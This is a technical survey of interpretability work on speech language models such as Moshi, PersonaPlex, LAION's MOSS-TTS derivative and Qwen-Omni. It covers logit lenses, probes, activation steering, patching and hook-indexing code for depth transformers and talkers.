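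In Moshi, the audio scores come from the depth transformer, whose output layers expect vectors of 1,024 numbers, so they can't be applied directly to backbone activations. There are three workarounds, which measure different things. Passing an intermediate backbone activation to the depth transformer in place of $z_s$ uses the model's own path to the audio scores, although the depth transformer was trained only on final backbone outputs. Training a linear layer to predict audio tokens from the activation also works, but that is a probe rather than a logit lens. Comparing the activation with the rows of an input embedding table is easiest because the widths match, but Kyutai never trained those tables to produce predictions.

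Kyutai trained Moshi to predict the user's audio tokens as well as its own, but a live system discards its predictions of the user's tokens because it has the real audio. The depth transformer in the Transformers library stops after Moshi's own eight codebooks, so it has no output for the user's next token.

### Interleaved models: one token per position

Interleaved speech-text models avoid the sum. Their training sequences switch between text and speech tokens from one word to the next, so each position holds one token. Spirit LM, the model in Modica and Landin's thesis, is one example. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) applied the logit lens to such models based on Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5.

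Since one softmax covers both kinds of token, the researchers could add up the probability on each kind. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model given speech, speech tokens had most of the probability up to layer 2, text tokens had most of it from then until about layer 25, and speech tokens did again in the last few layers. This pattern remained when the researchers counted only the top 200 tokens, to check whether the much larger text vocabulary had produced it by itself. With written input, text tokens had most of the probability throughout.

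The text tokens often matched the spoken words. Sternberg and colleagues counted a word as recovered if it was among the lens's top ten tokens at any layer and any position within the word. The lens recovered 61.9% of words in synthesized prompts and 71.7% in natural speech from seven collections. This measure is lenient because each word has many chances to match, but control words of similar frequency were recovered far less often. A linear probe recovered 87.7% and 89.4%, respectively. The lens also recovered the unspoken answer to 41.6% of factual prompts, such as "London" after "The capital of the United Kingdom is".

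This isn't a general property of speech models. The team trained versions of the Llama model on different data and measured the same recovery rate:

| Starting point | Share of interleaved data | Spoken words recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Trained text model | One third | 48.8% |
| Trained text model | Two thirds | 49.1% |
| Trained text model | Five sixths | 2.7% |
| Trained text model | None, but separate speech and text | 3.8% |
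| Random weights | One third | 2.2% |

Across models, the recovery rate correlated with how often the model preferred true spoken facts to false ones (Spearman's $\rho = 0.70$). Sternberg and colleagues say the correlation doesn't show that the models use the hidden transcription. Activation patching would be the obvious next way to test whether they do.

The signal usually appeared at only a few positions within a word, and sometimes built up gradually, with "white" first appearing as "why" and "kingdom" as "king". A researcher who reads one fixed frame per word could easily miss such a signal in Moshi too.

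### State inertia in full-duplex models

Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside PersonaPlex, Moshi and Raon-SpeechChat when a user interrupts them. Their paper, *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, is the main study to apply these methods to models like Moshi.

The experiment began with 100 synthesized user queries, each 15 to 20 seconds long and followed by 10 seconds of silence for the answer. While PersonaPlex listened, its output was mostly padding, but applying the logit lens to its middle layers produced words related to the user's sentence. For example, after the user said "their" in "their pros and cons", one decoded token was "pro". While PersonaPlex spoke, the decoded tokens were related to its own speech instead.

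Moshi's pretraining probably explains why a text lens can recover the user's words even though no stream transcribes the user. At that stage, Kyutai used a single audio stream containing all the speakers' voices and a text stream containing all their words, placed up to 0.6 seconds before or after the sound. When the text came after the sound, the backbone was learning to transcribe all the speakers. PersonaPlex started from Moshi's weights and could have inherited this ability.

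Chang and colleagues then defined two scores. Let $h^{(t)}$ be the activation at one layer and timestep, $m^{(t)}$ the model's own tokens and $u^{(t+1)}$ the user's next token. Generation affinity is the average probability that the lens gives to the model's own text and audio tokens:

$$S_{\text{gen}}(t)=\tfrac12\Big(P(m^{(t)}_{\text{audio}}\mid h^{(t)})+P(m^{(t)}_{\text{text}}\mid h^{(t)})\Big).$$

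Perception affinity is the probability it gives to the user's next audio token:

$$S_{\text{perc}}(t)=P(u^{(t+1)}_{\text{audio}}\mid h^{(t)}).$$

For audio, both scores use only the first codebook. It carries most of the linguistic content, and using it alone avoids the acoustic delay.

In ordinary turn-taking, perception affinity was high while the user spoke, then fell quickly as generation affinity rose. The last few layers, however, favoured the model's own tokens even while it listened, because the model has to output something in every frame, even if it's silence.

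For the interruption test, the researchers asked PersonaPlex an open question, let it answer for five seconds and then played one of the 100 queries over it. Perception affinity took 7 to 8 frames (about 0.6 seconds) to recover, but rose almost at once when PersonaPlex wasn't already speaking. Generation affinity stayed high for about 20 frames after an interruption, compared with 5 without one. The researchers call this delay state inertia.

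These two conditions allow a fair comparison of behaviour, but they wouldn't make a valid patching pair because they differ in the earlier conversation and in Moshi-side audio and text, as well as in the model's response to the user.

### Which matrix gave the audio probabilities?

The paper doesn't specify this. It uses one unembedding matrix, over one token vocabulary, for both text and audio. That would be accurate for an interleaved model, but in Moshi the only output layer that fits a backbone activation covers text alone. The decoded words are easy to reproduce with that layer, but the audio half of generation affinity and all of perception affinity need another method, such as one of the three workarounds above.

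The paper's thresholds don't settle this question. For PersonaPlex, a timestep counted as perceptive if the natural logarithm of perception affinity was at least −3.9, which is a probability of about 2%. Guessing among 2,048 tokens would give −7.6, so the threshold is well above chance if the vocabulary is one codebook. Raon's threshold was −9.5, which would be below chance for a codebook of that size.

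Anyone reproducing the scores could run into two problems. Moshi's audio tokens are numbers below 2,048, and its text layer has 32,000 rows, so looking up an audio token in the text layer returns a meaningless probability without an error. The paper's lens formula also omits the final normalization, which Moshi applies before its text layer and which Sternberg and colleagues include.

The steering results depend much less on this. Steering uses the scores only to sort timesteps into two groups, and a researcher could probably get similar groups by checking who is speaking. When Chang and colleagues projected the activations onto the main directions of variation, the two groups also formed separate clusters in most layers.

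### Steering towards the user

The perception vector is the average activation over perceptive timesteps minus the average over generative ones:

$$\mu=\bar h_{\text{perceptive}}-\bar h_{\text{generative}}.$$

A timestep belongs to one group if its score for that state reaches the threshold and its score for the other state doesn't. The researchers averaged the scores over layers 12 to 24 for this sorting, then steered a single layer:

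| Setting | PersonaPlex | Moshi | Raon-SpeechChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering layer | 23 | 23 | 26 |
| Strength $\alpha$ | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Length in frames | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Generation threshold (log) | −3.5 | −3.5 | −7.5 |
| Perception threshold (log) | −3.9 | −3.9 | −9.5 |

Steering starts when a detector picks up the user's voice, and its strength then falls linearly. For PersonaPlex, the strength is $5.5\mu$, $3.7\mu$ and $1.8\mu$ in three successive frames.

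To measure the effect, the team wrote 100 short questions that put the key word first, such as "Banana is a yellow fruit, right?" Half of the statements were true. GPT-4.1-mini judged from transcripts whether each spoken answer was correct and whether it named the first word or a synonym. The table gives the share of answers that passed, with one standard error.

| Model and measure | No interruption | Interruption | Interruption with steering |
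|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex, correct | 0.49 ± 0.05 | 0.28 ± 0.04 | 0.45 ± 0.05 |
| PersonaPlex, first word | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 0.40 ± 0.05 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |
| Moshi, correct | 0.43 ± 0.05 | 0.22 ± 0.04 | 0.34 ± 0.05 |
| Moshi, first word | 0.67 ± 0.05 | 0.29 ± 0.05 | 0.64 ± 0.05 |
| Raon, correct | 0.10 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.02 | 0.17 ± 0.03 |
| Raon, first word | 0.29 ± 0.05 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.24 ± 0.04 |

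The first-word results for PersonaPlex and Moshi are the most convincing. Steering reversed more than 90% of the drop caused by the interruption, and the gains are around five times their standard errors. Moshi's gain in correctness and Raon's gain on the first word are less than twice their standard errors, treating the conditions as independent.

Correctness is a weak measure because a model that agreed with every statement would be right about half the time. Neither PersonaPlex nor Moshi did better than that, even without an interruption. Moshi may well lean towards agreeing, since Kyutai's synthetic training conversations mostly contained questions with positive answers. Separate scores for true and false statements would show how much of the correctness result comes from agreeing. The first-word measure is too strict, because a plain "yes" fails even if the model heard everything.

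The PersonaPlex figures are probably also a little optimistic. The vector came from separate conversations, but the researchers searched for the best layer and strength on the same benchmark, and the table shows the results for the best setting. They don't report a control with a random vector of the same length, which Baroudi and colleagues included when they steered Qwen2-Audio. Without that control, it's hard to rule out that any large change to the activations at the right moment would interrupt the model's speech and help it listen. Forcing padding into the text stream for three frames would be another easy comparison.

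Two further results do support the researchers' explanation. After steering, attention from later timesteps to the first frames of the interruption increased, close to the level without an interruption. Steering also changed all three models' scores by no more than the margin of error on Full-Duplex-Bench, a more general test of conversation. Many interruptions in that test start with a phrase like "Hold on", which gives the model time to recover before the important words. But answer quality fell gradually when the team triggered the steering at random moments, so the detector has to be fairly reliable.

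The paper doesn't link to any code. For PersonaPlex, a replication could start from the repository by Roy and colleagues. Its offline script takes a recording of the user and a random seed, and saves the model's speech and text. The output audio is as long as the input, so the two speakers are easy to line up frame by frame.

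## Depth transformers that run inside each frame

Chang and colleagues steered the backbone, but Moshi's audio tokens come from the depth transformer, which runs eight times per frame. A hook that works on the backbone can therefore give misleading results on the depth transformer.

### From one vector to eight tokens

Code usually counts codebooks from 0, so in this section codebook 0 is the semantic one and codebooks 1 to 7 are acoustic. By the time the loop starts, the backbone has computed $z_s$ and the model has sampled the frame's text token. The rest goes like this:

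1. The depth transformer starts with an empty cache, the store of keys and values that lets attention read earlier positions.
2. A linear projection reduces $z_s$ from 4,096 numbers to 1,024, and the model adds an embedding of the text token.
3. The sum goes through the six layers and an output layer, which scores the 2,048 entries of codebook 0. The model samples the semantic token.
4. For codebook 1, the model projects $z_s$ again with different weights and adds an embedding of the semantic token. Attention now covers two positions.
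5. The loop continues to codebook 7, where attention covers all eight positions. The next frame starts with an empty cache again.

If $b$ is the codebook, $P_b$ its projection and $D_b$ its embedding table, the input to each run is

$$u_{s,b}=P_b\,z_s+D_b[\text{previous token}].$$

Because of the reset, an edit to a depth layer can affect later frames only by changing a sampled token, so in a teacher-forced run the edit stays inside its frame. A researcher who has saved $z_s$ and the frame's tokens can therefore patch that frame without rerunning the backbone.

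The SII-OpenMOSS team's *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a text-to-speech model with a similar loop, which the team calls a local transformer, but only the first run receives the backbone's output directly. Each later run takes only the previous token's embedding as input and gets information from the backbone's output by attending to the first position.

### Separate weights for each codebook

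Défossez and colleagues found that giving each codebook its own linear layers improved the model without slowing it down, because each run still uses only one set. According to Cohere Labs' *Adapting Moshi for Low-Resource Speech Translation*, the six layers have 617 million parameters, so a single run uses about 77 million.

One hook point can therefore cover eight different calculations. In the Transformers version, a linear module holds all eight weight matrices in one tensor and picks the right one on each call. A direction that means "louder" in the run for codebook 1 may mean nothing in the run for codebook 5, so each probe or steering vector should be specific to one codebook. A logit lens also has to use the output layer for the codebook that the run predicts.

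The projections allow more selective steering. Each $P_b$ maps 4,096 numbers to 1,024, so at least 3,072 independent directions in $z_s$ have no direct effect on codebook $b$. Adding a vector $v$ with $P_0v=0$ to $z_s$ would change the text scores but not the projected vector for the semantic token. In that frame, any change in the semantic token could come only from a different text token.

### Which token a call belongs to

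Suppose a hook on a depth layer numbers its calls from 0. If the layer runs $K$ times per frame, call $n$ belongs to

$$\text{frame}=\lfloor n/K\rfloor,\qquad \text{codebook}=n \bmod K.$$

Ten seconds of Moshi is 125 frames, so each backbone layer fires 125 times and each depth layer 1,000 times. If a researcher treats the depth calls as frames, the recording appears to last 80 seconds. Some of those calls are:

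| Call | Frame | Codebook | Previous token | Sound the new token describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Text | Frame 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 7 | Codebook 6 | None yet |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | Text | Frame 1 |
| 437 | 54 | 5 | Codebook 4 | Frame 53 |
| 999 | 124 | 7 | Codebook 6 | Frame 123 |

The last column differs from the second because of the one-frame acoustic delay. The fourth column matters because call 437 takes in a token from codebook 4 but predicts one from codebook 5, so researchers have to state which of the two they use as the label.

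The arithmetic depends on $K$, which isn't always the number of codebooks:

| Model | Tokens or decisions per frame | Depth runs per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 8 audio tokens | 8 |
| MOSS-TTS-Local-Transformer, March 2026 | 1 text or padding token, 32 audio tokens | 33 |
| MOSS-TTS-Local-Transformer v1.5 | 1 stop decision, 12 audio tokens | Probably 12 |
| Cohere Labs' translation model | 7 audio tokens | 7 or 8 |

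For the third model, LMSYS's *MOSS-TTS Local Transformer v1.5 on SGLang-Omni* (2026) reports 13 sampling operations per frame. A derivative with the same layout has one "frame slot" and eleven further steps, so the transformer probably runs only 12 times per frame, with the first run providing both the stop decision and the first audio token. Dividing the call index by 13 instead of 12 would put the last call of a ten-second clip in frame 115 instead of frame 124. The smaller MOSS-TTS-Nano has 16 codebooks, according to *RSE-TTS* (2026), so even models in the same family need different divisors.

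Cohere Labs' model uses Moshi's depth transformer, but the model's backbone predicts codebook 0. The depth transformer predicts the other seven codebooks over eight positions, and the first position has no text token. Code calls the depth transformer seven times per frame if it processes the first two positions together, or eight times if it processes them separately.

Even with the right $K$, the count can start in the wrong place:

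- **Prefill.** With a two-second prompt, Transformers' `generate()` runs the backbone once over all the prompt frames. The depth transformer runs only for the new frames, so its call 0 belongs to frame 25.
- **Warm-up.** A server may process some silence before a conversation to get the GPU ready. Four warm-up frames add 32 depth calls, and the first real frame then appears as frame 4.
- **Nested generation.** Transformers runs the depth loop through a second `generate()` inside the main one. A hook on the depth decoder fires for each of the eight forward passes, not once for the nested `generate()`.
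- **Teacher forcing.** When the caller supplies target tokens, each depth layer fires only once for the whole recording. Its output has the frames in the first dimension and the codebooks in the second, so dividing the call number would be meaningless.

During generation, it's safer to let the backbone mark the frames:

```python
now = {"frame": -1, "book": 0}
saved = {}

def first(output):
    return output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output

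def on_backbone(module, args, output):
    now["frame"] += first(output).shape[1]
    now["book"] = 0

def on_depth(module, args, output):
    key = (now["frame"], now["book"])
    saved[key] = first(output).detach().to("cpu", copy=True)
    now["book"] += 1
```

The first hook goes on one backbone layer and the second on one depth layer. The frame number starts at −1 because Transformers puts an initial position before the prompt by default. After a warm-up, the user has to reset the frame number to −1 and empty `saved`. Checking that `book` reaches 8 before each new frame will catch a wrong value of $K$.

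### The same loop in nnsight

In nnsight, iteration 437 of a depth layer corresponds to frame 54, codebook 5. To steer only the semantic tokens in frames 100 to 124, the loop would cover `tracer.iter[800:1000]` and add the steering vector only when `step % 8 == 0`.

Reading the backbone and the depth transformer in the same loop fails on its second pass. The block first requests the backbone's second output, which belongs to frame 1. It then requests the depth layer's second output, which belongs to frame 0, codebook 1, and has already gone by. Putting the two loops in separate invokes avoids this. With the `Conversation` wrapper around Kyutai's code, that would look like this:

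```python
depth_layer = conv.lm_gen.lm_model.depformer.layers[3]

with conv.trace() as tracer:
    with tracer.invoke(user_codes):
        backbone = nnsight.save([])
        for step in tracer.iter[:n]:
            backbone.append(layer.output.cpu())
    with tracer.invoke():
        depth = nnsight.save([])
        for step in tracer.iter[:8 * n]:
            depth.append(depth_layer.output.cpu())

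depth = torch.stack(depth).reshape(n, 8, -1)
```

For one ten-second recording, `depth` has the shape 125 × 8 × 1,024, and `depth[54, 5]` is the vector from call 437.

### What LAION's probes found

In August 2026, LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets and models, probed and steered a text-to-speech model that has this kind of loop. LAION's *Directing a speech model* describes the model, which is derived from MOSS-TTS and performs a written line in English or German according to a stage direction. Unlike Moshi, it doesn't take in another speaker's audio while it talks, so its activations don't mix that audio with its own.

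When LAION requested an emotion at an intensity between the 90th and 98th percentile, the model produced roughly the 35th, and four training objectives hadn't fixed this. LAION's *What is written in the activations* (2026) examines whether the information about emotion exists inside the model and whether steering can use it.

The team recorded activations at 38 places, which it calls taps: the embeddings, the outputs of 35 of the backbone's 36 layers, the final normalization, and the frame slot (the first position of the depth loop) of the one-layer local transformer. In this model, the local transformer receives the output of the final normalization unchanged, but its frame-slot state is quite different from that output (cosine similarity 0.156).

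All of the recordings, about 388,000, were teacher-forced. For each one, LAION averaged each tap over the last fifth of the speech, up to eight seconds. It then trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict scores that other models had given the clip. The table shows $R^2$, the share of variation in the scores that a probe explains, on voices it hadn't seen in training. The last column is for a probe given only metadata such as the speaker, language and duration.

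| Property | Best tap | $R^2$ | Metadata only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 voice qualities, such as pace and breathiness | Layer 12 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Genuineness | Layer 23 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| How naturally sighs and laughs blend in | Layer 22 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 40 emotions | Layer 20 | 0.43 | 0.05 |

A fifth probe reached only 0.13, but LAION discounts this result because the probe had to predict one of many scores without knowing which. Removing the emotion caption from the prompt lowered $R^2$ by at most 0.015, so the probes weren't just recovering the caption. Results for individual emotions varied widely around the average, from 0.18 to 0.67.

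The emotion probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.433 at layer 20 to 0.262 at the final normalization, so 39% of the emotion variance that a probe could decode was gone before the local transformer started. LAION considers this loss a possible reason for the weak emotions but doesn't claim to have shown it. Some loss near the output could also be normal, because the last backbone state only has to specify the next frame, while the middle layers' information about earlier frames stays available through the backbone's cache. LAION hasn't yet made the same comparison for voice qualities, which the model controls well. A similar drop there would make the loss a poor explanation for the weak emotions.

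### Steering that destroyed the speech

For each emotion, LAION subtracted the average activation of clips in the bottom 1% from that of clips in the top 1%. It first limited both groups to their better-quality recordings, because the most intense clips also tended to sound less genuine. During generation, it then changed the activation $h$ to

$$h'=h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

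So $\alpha=0.5$ adds a vector half as long as the activation itself. LAION tested 27 combinations of vector, place and strength on six emotions in two languages. These are the most informative ones:

| Vector and place | $\alpha$ | Word error rate | Length error | Emotion percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 0.094 | 0.01 s | 0.458 |
| Emotion, layer 20 | 0.5 | 1.139 | 0.27 s | 0.422 |
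| Random, layer 20 | 0.5 | 0.949 | 0.00 s | 0.369 |
| Emotion, layer 20 | 1 | 1.082 | 1.27 s | 0.362 |
| Random, layer 20 | 1 | 2.065 | 0.04 s | 0.398 |
| Emotion, layer 20 | 2 | 0.989 | 7.66 s | 0.391 |
| Random, layer 20 | 2 | 0.996 | 9.59 s | 0.341 |
| Emotion, final normalization | 1 | 1.152 | 0.26 s | 0.351 |
| Emotion, frame slot | 1 | 0.863 | 1.32 s | 0.375 |
| Quality, layer 22 | 2 | 1.030 | 13.76 s | 0.548 |

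Even the weakest steering made the speech unintelligible, and the emotion vector at layer 20 lowered the emotion percentile at every positive strength. Negative strengths and steering several layers at once also ruined the output.

The last row shows that automatic scores can be misleading. It has the highest emotion percentile in the grid and perfect percentiles for genuineness and blend, but the raw scores were 1.31 out of 6 and 1.97 out of 10. The percentiles were inflated because the conversion from raw scores failed on audio that wasn't speech. Without the word error rate, this row would have looked like a great success.

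LAION suggests several explanations. An average over many frames may not be a usable direction for steering the model. Vectors from teacher-forced runs may not suit free-running generation, and audio tokens may tolerate less disturbance than text tokens. The emotion vectors also point away from quality, with a cosine of −0.75 at layer 20 and −0.954 at the frame slot. That can't fully explain the failure, since removing the quality component from the vector didn't fix the speech.

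### Were the steps too large?

A random direction also destroyed the speech at $\alpha=0.5$, so the collapse doesn't need a cause specific to emotion. Ranking the vectors by damage means little when the clips are unintelligible, and the order isn't consistent. LAION points out that the random vector did about twice as much damage as the emotion vector at $\alpha=1$, but it did less at $\alpha=0.5$. LAION is right to conclude, more narrowly, that nothing in the grid shows the emotion vector affecting its own emotion in a way that a random vector doesn't.

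The steps were large. A random direction in 2,560 dimensions is almost at right angles to the activation, so adding it with $\alpha=0.5$ turns the activation by about 27 degrees, and with $\alpha=1$ by 45 degrees. LAION did this in every generated frame, or 125 times in a ten-second clip.

Chang and colleagues, by contrast, steered full-duplex models for only three frames, with falling strength, and the models still answered intelligibly. Their strength of 5.5 can't be compared with LAION's 0.5 without knowing the lengths of the vectors, because it multiplies a raw difference between averages. The aims also differed, since three frames may be enough to make a model listen, whereas an angry delivery has to last for the whole sentence.

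Steering at every position isn't always harmful. When Baroudi and colleagues did this in Qwen2-Audio with a normal prompt, their random vector barely changed the word error rate. But Qwen2-Audio outputs text, so we can't tell from this comparison whether LAION's vectors were too strong or speech generation is easier to disrupt.

A better test would first use the random vector to find the largest $\alpha$ that keeps the word error rate close to 0.094. It could then apply the emotion vector at that strength, both continuously and in short bursts. LAION also recommends trying values below 0.5 and estimates that this would take an afternoon. So far, the study shows only that large, continuous steering fails in one text-to-speech model, so the emotion directions may still be useful.

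### Backbone or depth transformer?

The 39% loss occurs in the backbone, between layer 20 and the final normalization. The probes provide much less information about the depth loop, because LAION recorded only its first position and not the eleven later runs in each frame.

The cause of the steering collapse is harder to identify. An edit at layer 20 can do damage in three ways: it changes the vector that the local transformer receives, it changes what later backbone layers store in their cache, and it produces bad tokens that return to the backbone in the next frame. Steering the final normalization rules out the second, since no backbone layer comes after it, but the word error rate was still 1.152. Disturbing the local transformer's input is therefore enough to ruin the speech, at least when the bad tokens feed back.

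The frame slot had the lowest error rate of any steered condition, but at 0.863 it was still too high to be useful. If LAION edited the output of the single layer there, the later runs never received the edit directly, because their attention reads keys and values computed from the layer's input. The edit could then have directly changed only the stop decision and the first audio token, and affected the rest of the output through them. The stop decision may also explain the length errors. Four of the quality-vector conditions missed the requested length by exactly 13.76 seconds, as if every clip had run to a fixed limit.

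Cohere Labs replaced Moshi's backbone with a text model of about 3 billion parameters and trained it to translate speech between Turkish and Hindi. In the depth transformer, the team froze the six layers and trained only the input and output layers. The model's text translations scored about 25 on chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. Transcripts of its speech scored only 3.7 into Turkish and 9.6 into Hindi, while transcripts of the reference recordings scored 92.1 and 86.6.

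The team blames the frozen depth transformer, but two other causes are plausible. The new backbone itself predicts the semantic token, so unintelligible speech could start there. The team also delayed each codebook by one frame more than the one before it, while Moshi delays all seven acoustic codebooks equally. The frozen layers had learned to combine acoustic tokens from the same frame, but in the new model they received tokens from different frames.

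A patching experiment could separate the two parts more cleanly. In LAION's model, a researcher would take a real recording of angry speech and run it teacher-forced twice, once with a stage direction for anger and once with one for calm. The audio tokens are identical in both runs, so the frames line up and only the effect of the direction differs. The researcher saves the backbone's final output from each run, $z^{\text{angry}}_s$ and $z^{\text{calm}}_s$. Patching one in place of the other at the local transformer's input, with the recorded tokens $a$ unchanged, gives

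$$\Delta_b=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\Big[\log p(a_{s,b}\mid z^{\text{angry}}_s,a_{s,<b})-\log p(a_{s,b}\mid z^{\text{calm}}_s,a_{s,<b})\Big],$$

where $S$ is the number of frames. A positive $\Delta_b$ means that the backbone passes on something about the direction and the local transformer uses it to choose codebook $b$. If $\Delta_b$ is near zero for every codebook, a probe on the two sets of vectors can help locate the problem. If the probe can't tell them apart, the backbone probably lost the information. If it can, the information arrived and the local transformer made no use of it. The first second or so matters most, because after that the angry recording itself reveals the emotion in both runs.

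The same method works for the steering failure, with steered and unsteered vectors in place of angry and calm ones. The recording fixes the tokens, so bad tokens can't feed back into the model. Any drop in the probability of the correct tokens is therefore the direct effect of the changed vector. In Moshi, the researcher could also patch $z_s$ for codebook 0 alone or for codebooks 1 to 7 alone, because each run projects $z_s$ separately.

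## Talkers and vocoders outside the backbone

Moshi's backbone passes a single vector, $z_s$, to the depth transformer, but Qwen's omni models pass several kinds of data from the thinker to the talker and on to the vocoder. These data determine which edits to the thinker can change the voice.

### From thinker to waveform

In Qwen2.5-Omni, the talker receives the thinker's hidden states plus embeddings of the text tokens that the thinker samples. *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes how a flow-matching transformer then turns the talker's speech tokens into a mel spectrogram, which a vocoder called BigVGAN turns into a waveform.

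Qwen3-Omni changed nearly every step:

| Step | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Thinker to talker, for text | Hidden states and token embeddings | Token embeddings |
| Thinker to talker, for audio and images | Hidden states | Hidden states |
| Talker's output | One speech token per step | Codebook 0 of each frame |
| Residual codebooks | None | 15 tokens from the code predictor |
| Sound | Flow-matching transformer, then BigVGAN | Code2Wav |

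The code predictor, which the Qwen team calls the MTP module, is the small transformer that runs inside each frame.

The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* justifies dropping the hidden states for text by arguing that a token and its embedding carry the same information. Dropping them also lets other software check or rewrite the thinker's text before the talker voices it. The talker still needs hidden states for audio, for example to preserve a speaker's tone in speech translation.

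vLLM-Omni's *Adding an Omni-Modality Model* lists the tensors that cross this boundary: the thinker's token embeddings and its hidden states at layer 24. The first transfer covers the whole prompt. After that, only the embedding of each new text token crosses, according to vLLM (2026).

A researcher who steers layer 16 of Qwen3-Omni's thinker while it writes an answer, hoping for a more cheerful voice, can change the delivery only by changing the words, because the talker never receives the steered activations. Applying the same vector at the positions of the user's audio can affect the talker directly, as long as the edit comes before the layer that the talker reads from. In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering during the answer can reach the talker too, so a steering result from that model may not hold for Qwen3-Omni.

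The `accept_hidden_layer` setting specifies the layer number. Its default is 18 in Hugging Face's *Qwen3-Omni-MOE*, but a model configuration on Hugging Face sets it to 24, so the loaded model's value is worth checking. Entry 24 of `hidden_states` is the output of `layers[23]`. Steering a few layers earlier is safer than steering `layers[23]` itself, because Transformers may record the output before the researcher's hook edits it.

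Text and sound don't line up inside the talker either. In each frame, the talker adds the embedding of the next text token to its input, or a padding embedding once the text runs out. It receives all of a ten-token sentence in about 0.8 seconds but takes around three seconds to say it. A probe that pairs each talker frame with the text token added in that frame would soon be using text several words ahead of the speech.

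### Newer models

Alibaba's later, closed models keep this chain. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a change to the talker, which now reads text and speech tokens from one interleaved sequence instead of adding them together in each frame. If the weights were open, this would make it easier to tell text positions from speech positions.

Some open models reuse parts of Qwen3-Omni. Chen (2026), in *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker*, mentions two full-duplex systems built on Qwen3-Omni, D2 and DuplexOmni. DuplexOmni retrains the original talker, while D2 keeps it frozen, so hook code written for the original talker should mostly work on D2.

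The last stage varies more in other models. The *vLLM-Omni Technical Report* lists the MOSS-TTS models with a talker and a codec, GLM-TTS with a talker and a vocoder, Ming-omni-tts with a language model and an audio autoencoder, and dots.tts with a single talker. A tool built for three stages would fit only some of these.

### One call to generate()

In Transformers, a single call to `model.generate()` runs the thinker until the text is complete, then the talker, then the vocoder, and returns the text and the waveform. Settings for the thinker and talker have separate prefixes, such as `thinker_do_sample` and `talker_do_sample`.

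A hook on the thinker records the activations that produce the model's words, but not those in the talker that set the pitch and pauses. In nnsight, the user can loop over the thinker's text tokens and then the talker's frames.

The talker may not even be in memory. Hugging Face's *Qwen2.5-Omni* recommends `Qwen2_5OmniThinkerForConditionalGeneration` for text output, which loads only the thinker. Setting `enable_audio_output=False` on the full class drops the talker and vocoder too, and saves about 2 gigabytes. Other software makes the same choice:

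- The Qwen2.5-Omni class in vLLM contains the audio encoder, the vision encoder and the language model.
- NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.qwen2_5_omni.model* deletes the talker and vocoder weights when it loads a checkpoint.
- Training code from ByteDance (2025) leaves the talker and vocoder layers out of its generated Qwen3-Omni module.

Even with all the weights loaded, the talker runs only if the user requests audio (Red Hat, 2026). Listing the modules will show whether the talker was loaded, and counting hook calls will show whether it ran.

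Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni can generate audio only with a batch size of one, according to their documentation. When the outcome is speech, researchers therefore cannot put the clean, corrupted and patched runs in one batch, as they can with Qwen2-Audio. They have to save the donor activation in one run and insert it in another. Thinker-only experiments can still use batches.

### Patching the hand-off

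In Transformers' Qwen3-Omni, the thinker's hidden states pass through a module called `hidden_projection` on their way into the talker, and text embeddings pass through `text_projection`. Both are good places for hooks. This code tests whether the user's tone of voice affects the talker's delivery:

```python
donor = []

def save(module, args, output):
    donor.append(output.detach().clone())

def swap(module, args, output):
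    return donor[0]

def speak(inputs, hook=None):
    handle = None
    if hook is not None:
        handle = model.talker.hidden_projection.register_forward_hook(hook)
    try:
        return model.generate(**inputs, thinker_do_sample=False)
    finally:
        if handle is not None:
            handle.remove()

speak(angry, save)
text, plain = speak(calm)
text_again, patched = speak(calm, swap)
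```

The inputs `angry` and `calm` contain the same question spoken in two tones. The recordings must be equally long so that they fill the same number of positions. The patch doesn't touch the thinker, so `text` and `text_again` should match, and a consistent difference between `plain` and `patched` must come from the hidden states. The talker samples its tokens, so each condition needs several random seeds.

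One of Chen's results is weak evidence that this route matters. Chen fine-tuned the talker on one Chinese and one English voice, using text prompts. The English voice stayed stable when users typed English questions, but when they spoke the questions, it drifted towards the Chinese speaker, and its similarity to its own earlier answers fell from 0.995 to 0.81. Chen suspects that the fine-tuning tied the voice to the prompt's language more than to the chosen speaker. But the language was English in both cases, and the obvious difference in the talker's input is the hidden states for the audio. Patching those states would directly test whether they cause the drift.

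### Where gradients stop

If the attribution patching score depends on the final sound, the gradient has to pass back through the vocoder, the talker and the thinker, and there are two kinds of obstacle along the way.

The first is sampling. Let $\ell$ be a set of scores, $c$ the token that the model samples from them and $E[c]$ the embedding that the next network reads. With the random draw fixed, a tiny change in $\ell$ usually leaves $c$ the same, so

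$$\frac{\partial E[c]}{\partial \ell}=0 .$$

The embedding jumps where $c$ switches to another token, so the derivative doesn't exist there. Qwen3-Omni samples 16 audio tokens per frame, or 200 per second of speech, in addition to the text tokens.

The second obstacle is in the software. Transformers runs `generate()` with gradient tracking off, so PyTorch doesn't record the operations that a backward pass needs. vLLM-Omni detaches the tensors it sends from the thinker to the talker, and converts the audio tokens to plain Python integers before passing them to the vocoder. A researcher could avoid these problems by calling the networks directly, but the sampled tokens would still block the gradient.

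The usual substitute is to score a recording instead of generating one. A codec encodes the recording, the talker and code predictor read its tokens in a teacher-forced run, and the score is their average log-probability per frame:

$$m=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=0}^{15}\log p(c_{t,k}\mid \text{text},\,c_{<t},\,c_{t,<k}).$$

Here $c_{t,k}$ is the token from codebook $k$ in frame $t$. Nothing is sampled, so the gradient of $m$ reaches every layer of the talker. If gradient tracking is on, the gradient can also pass through `hidden_projection` into the thinker's layers at the audio positions.

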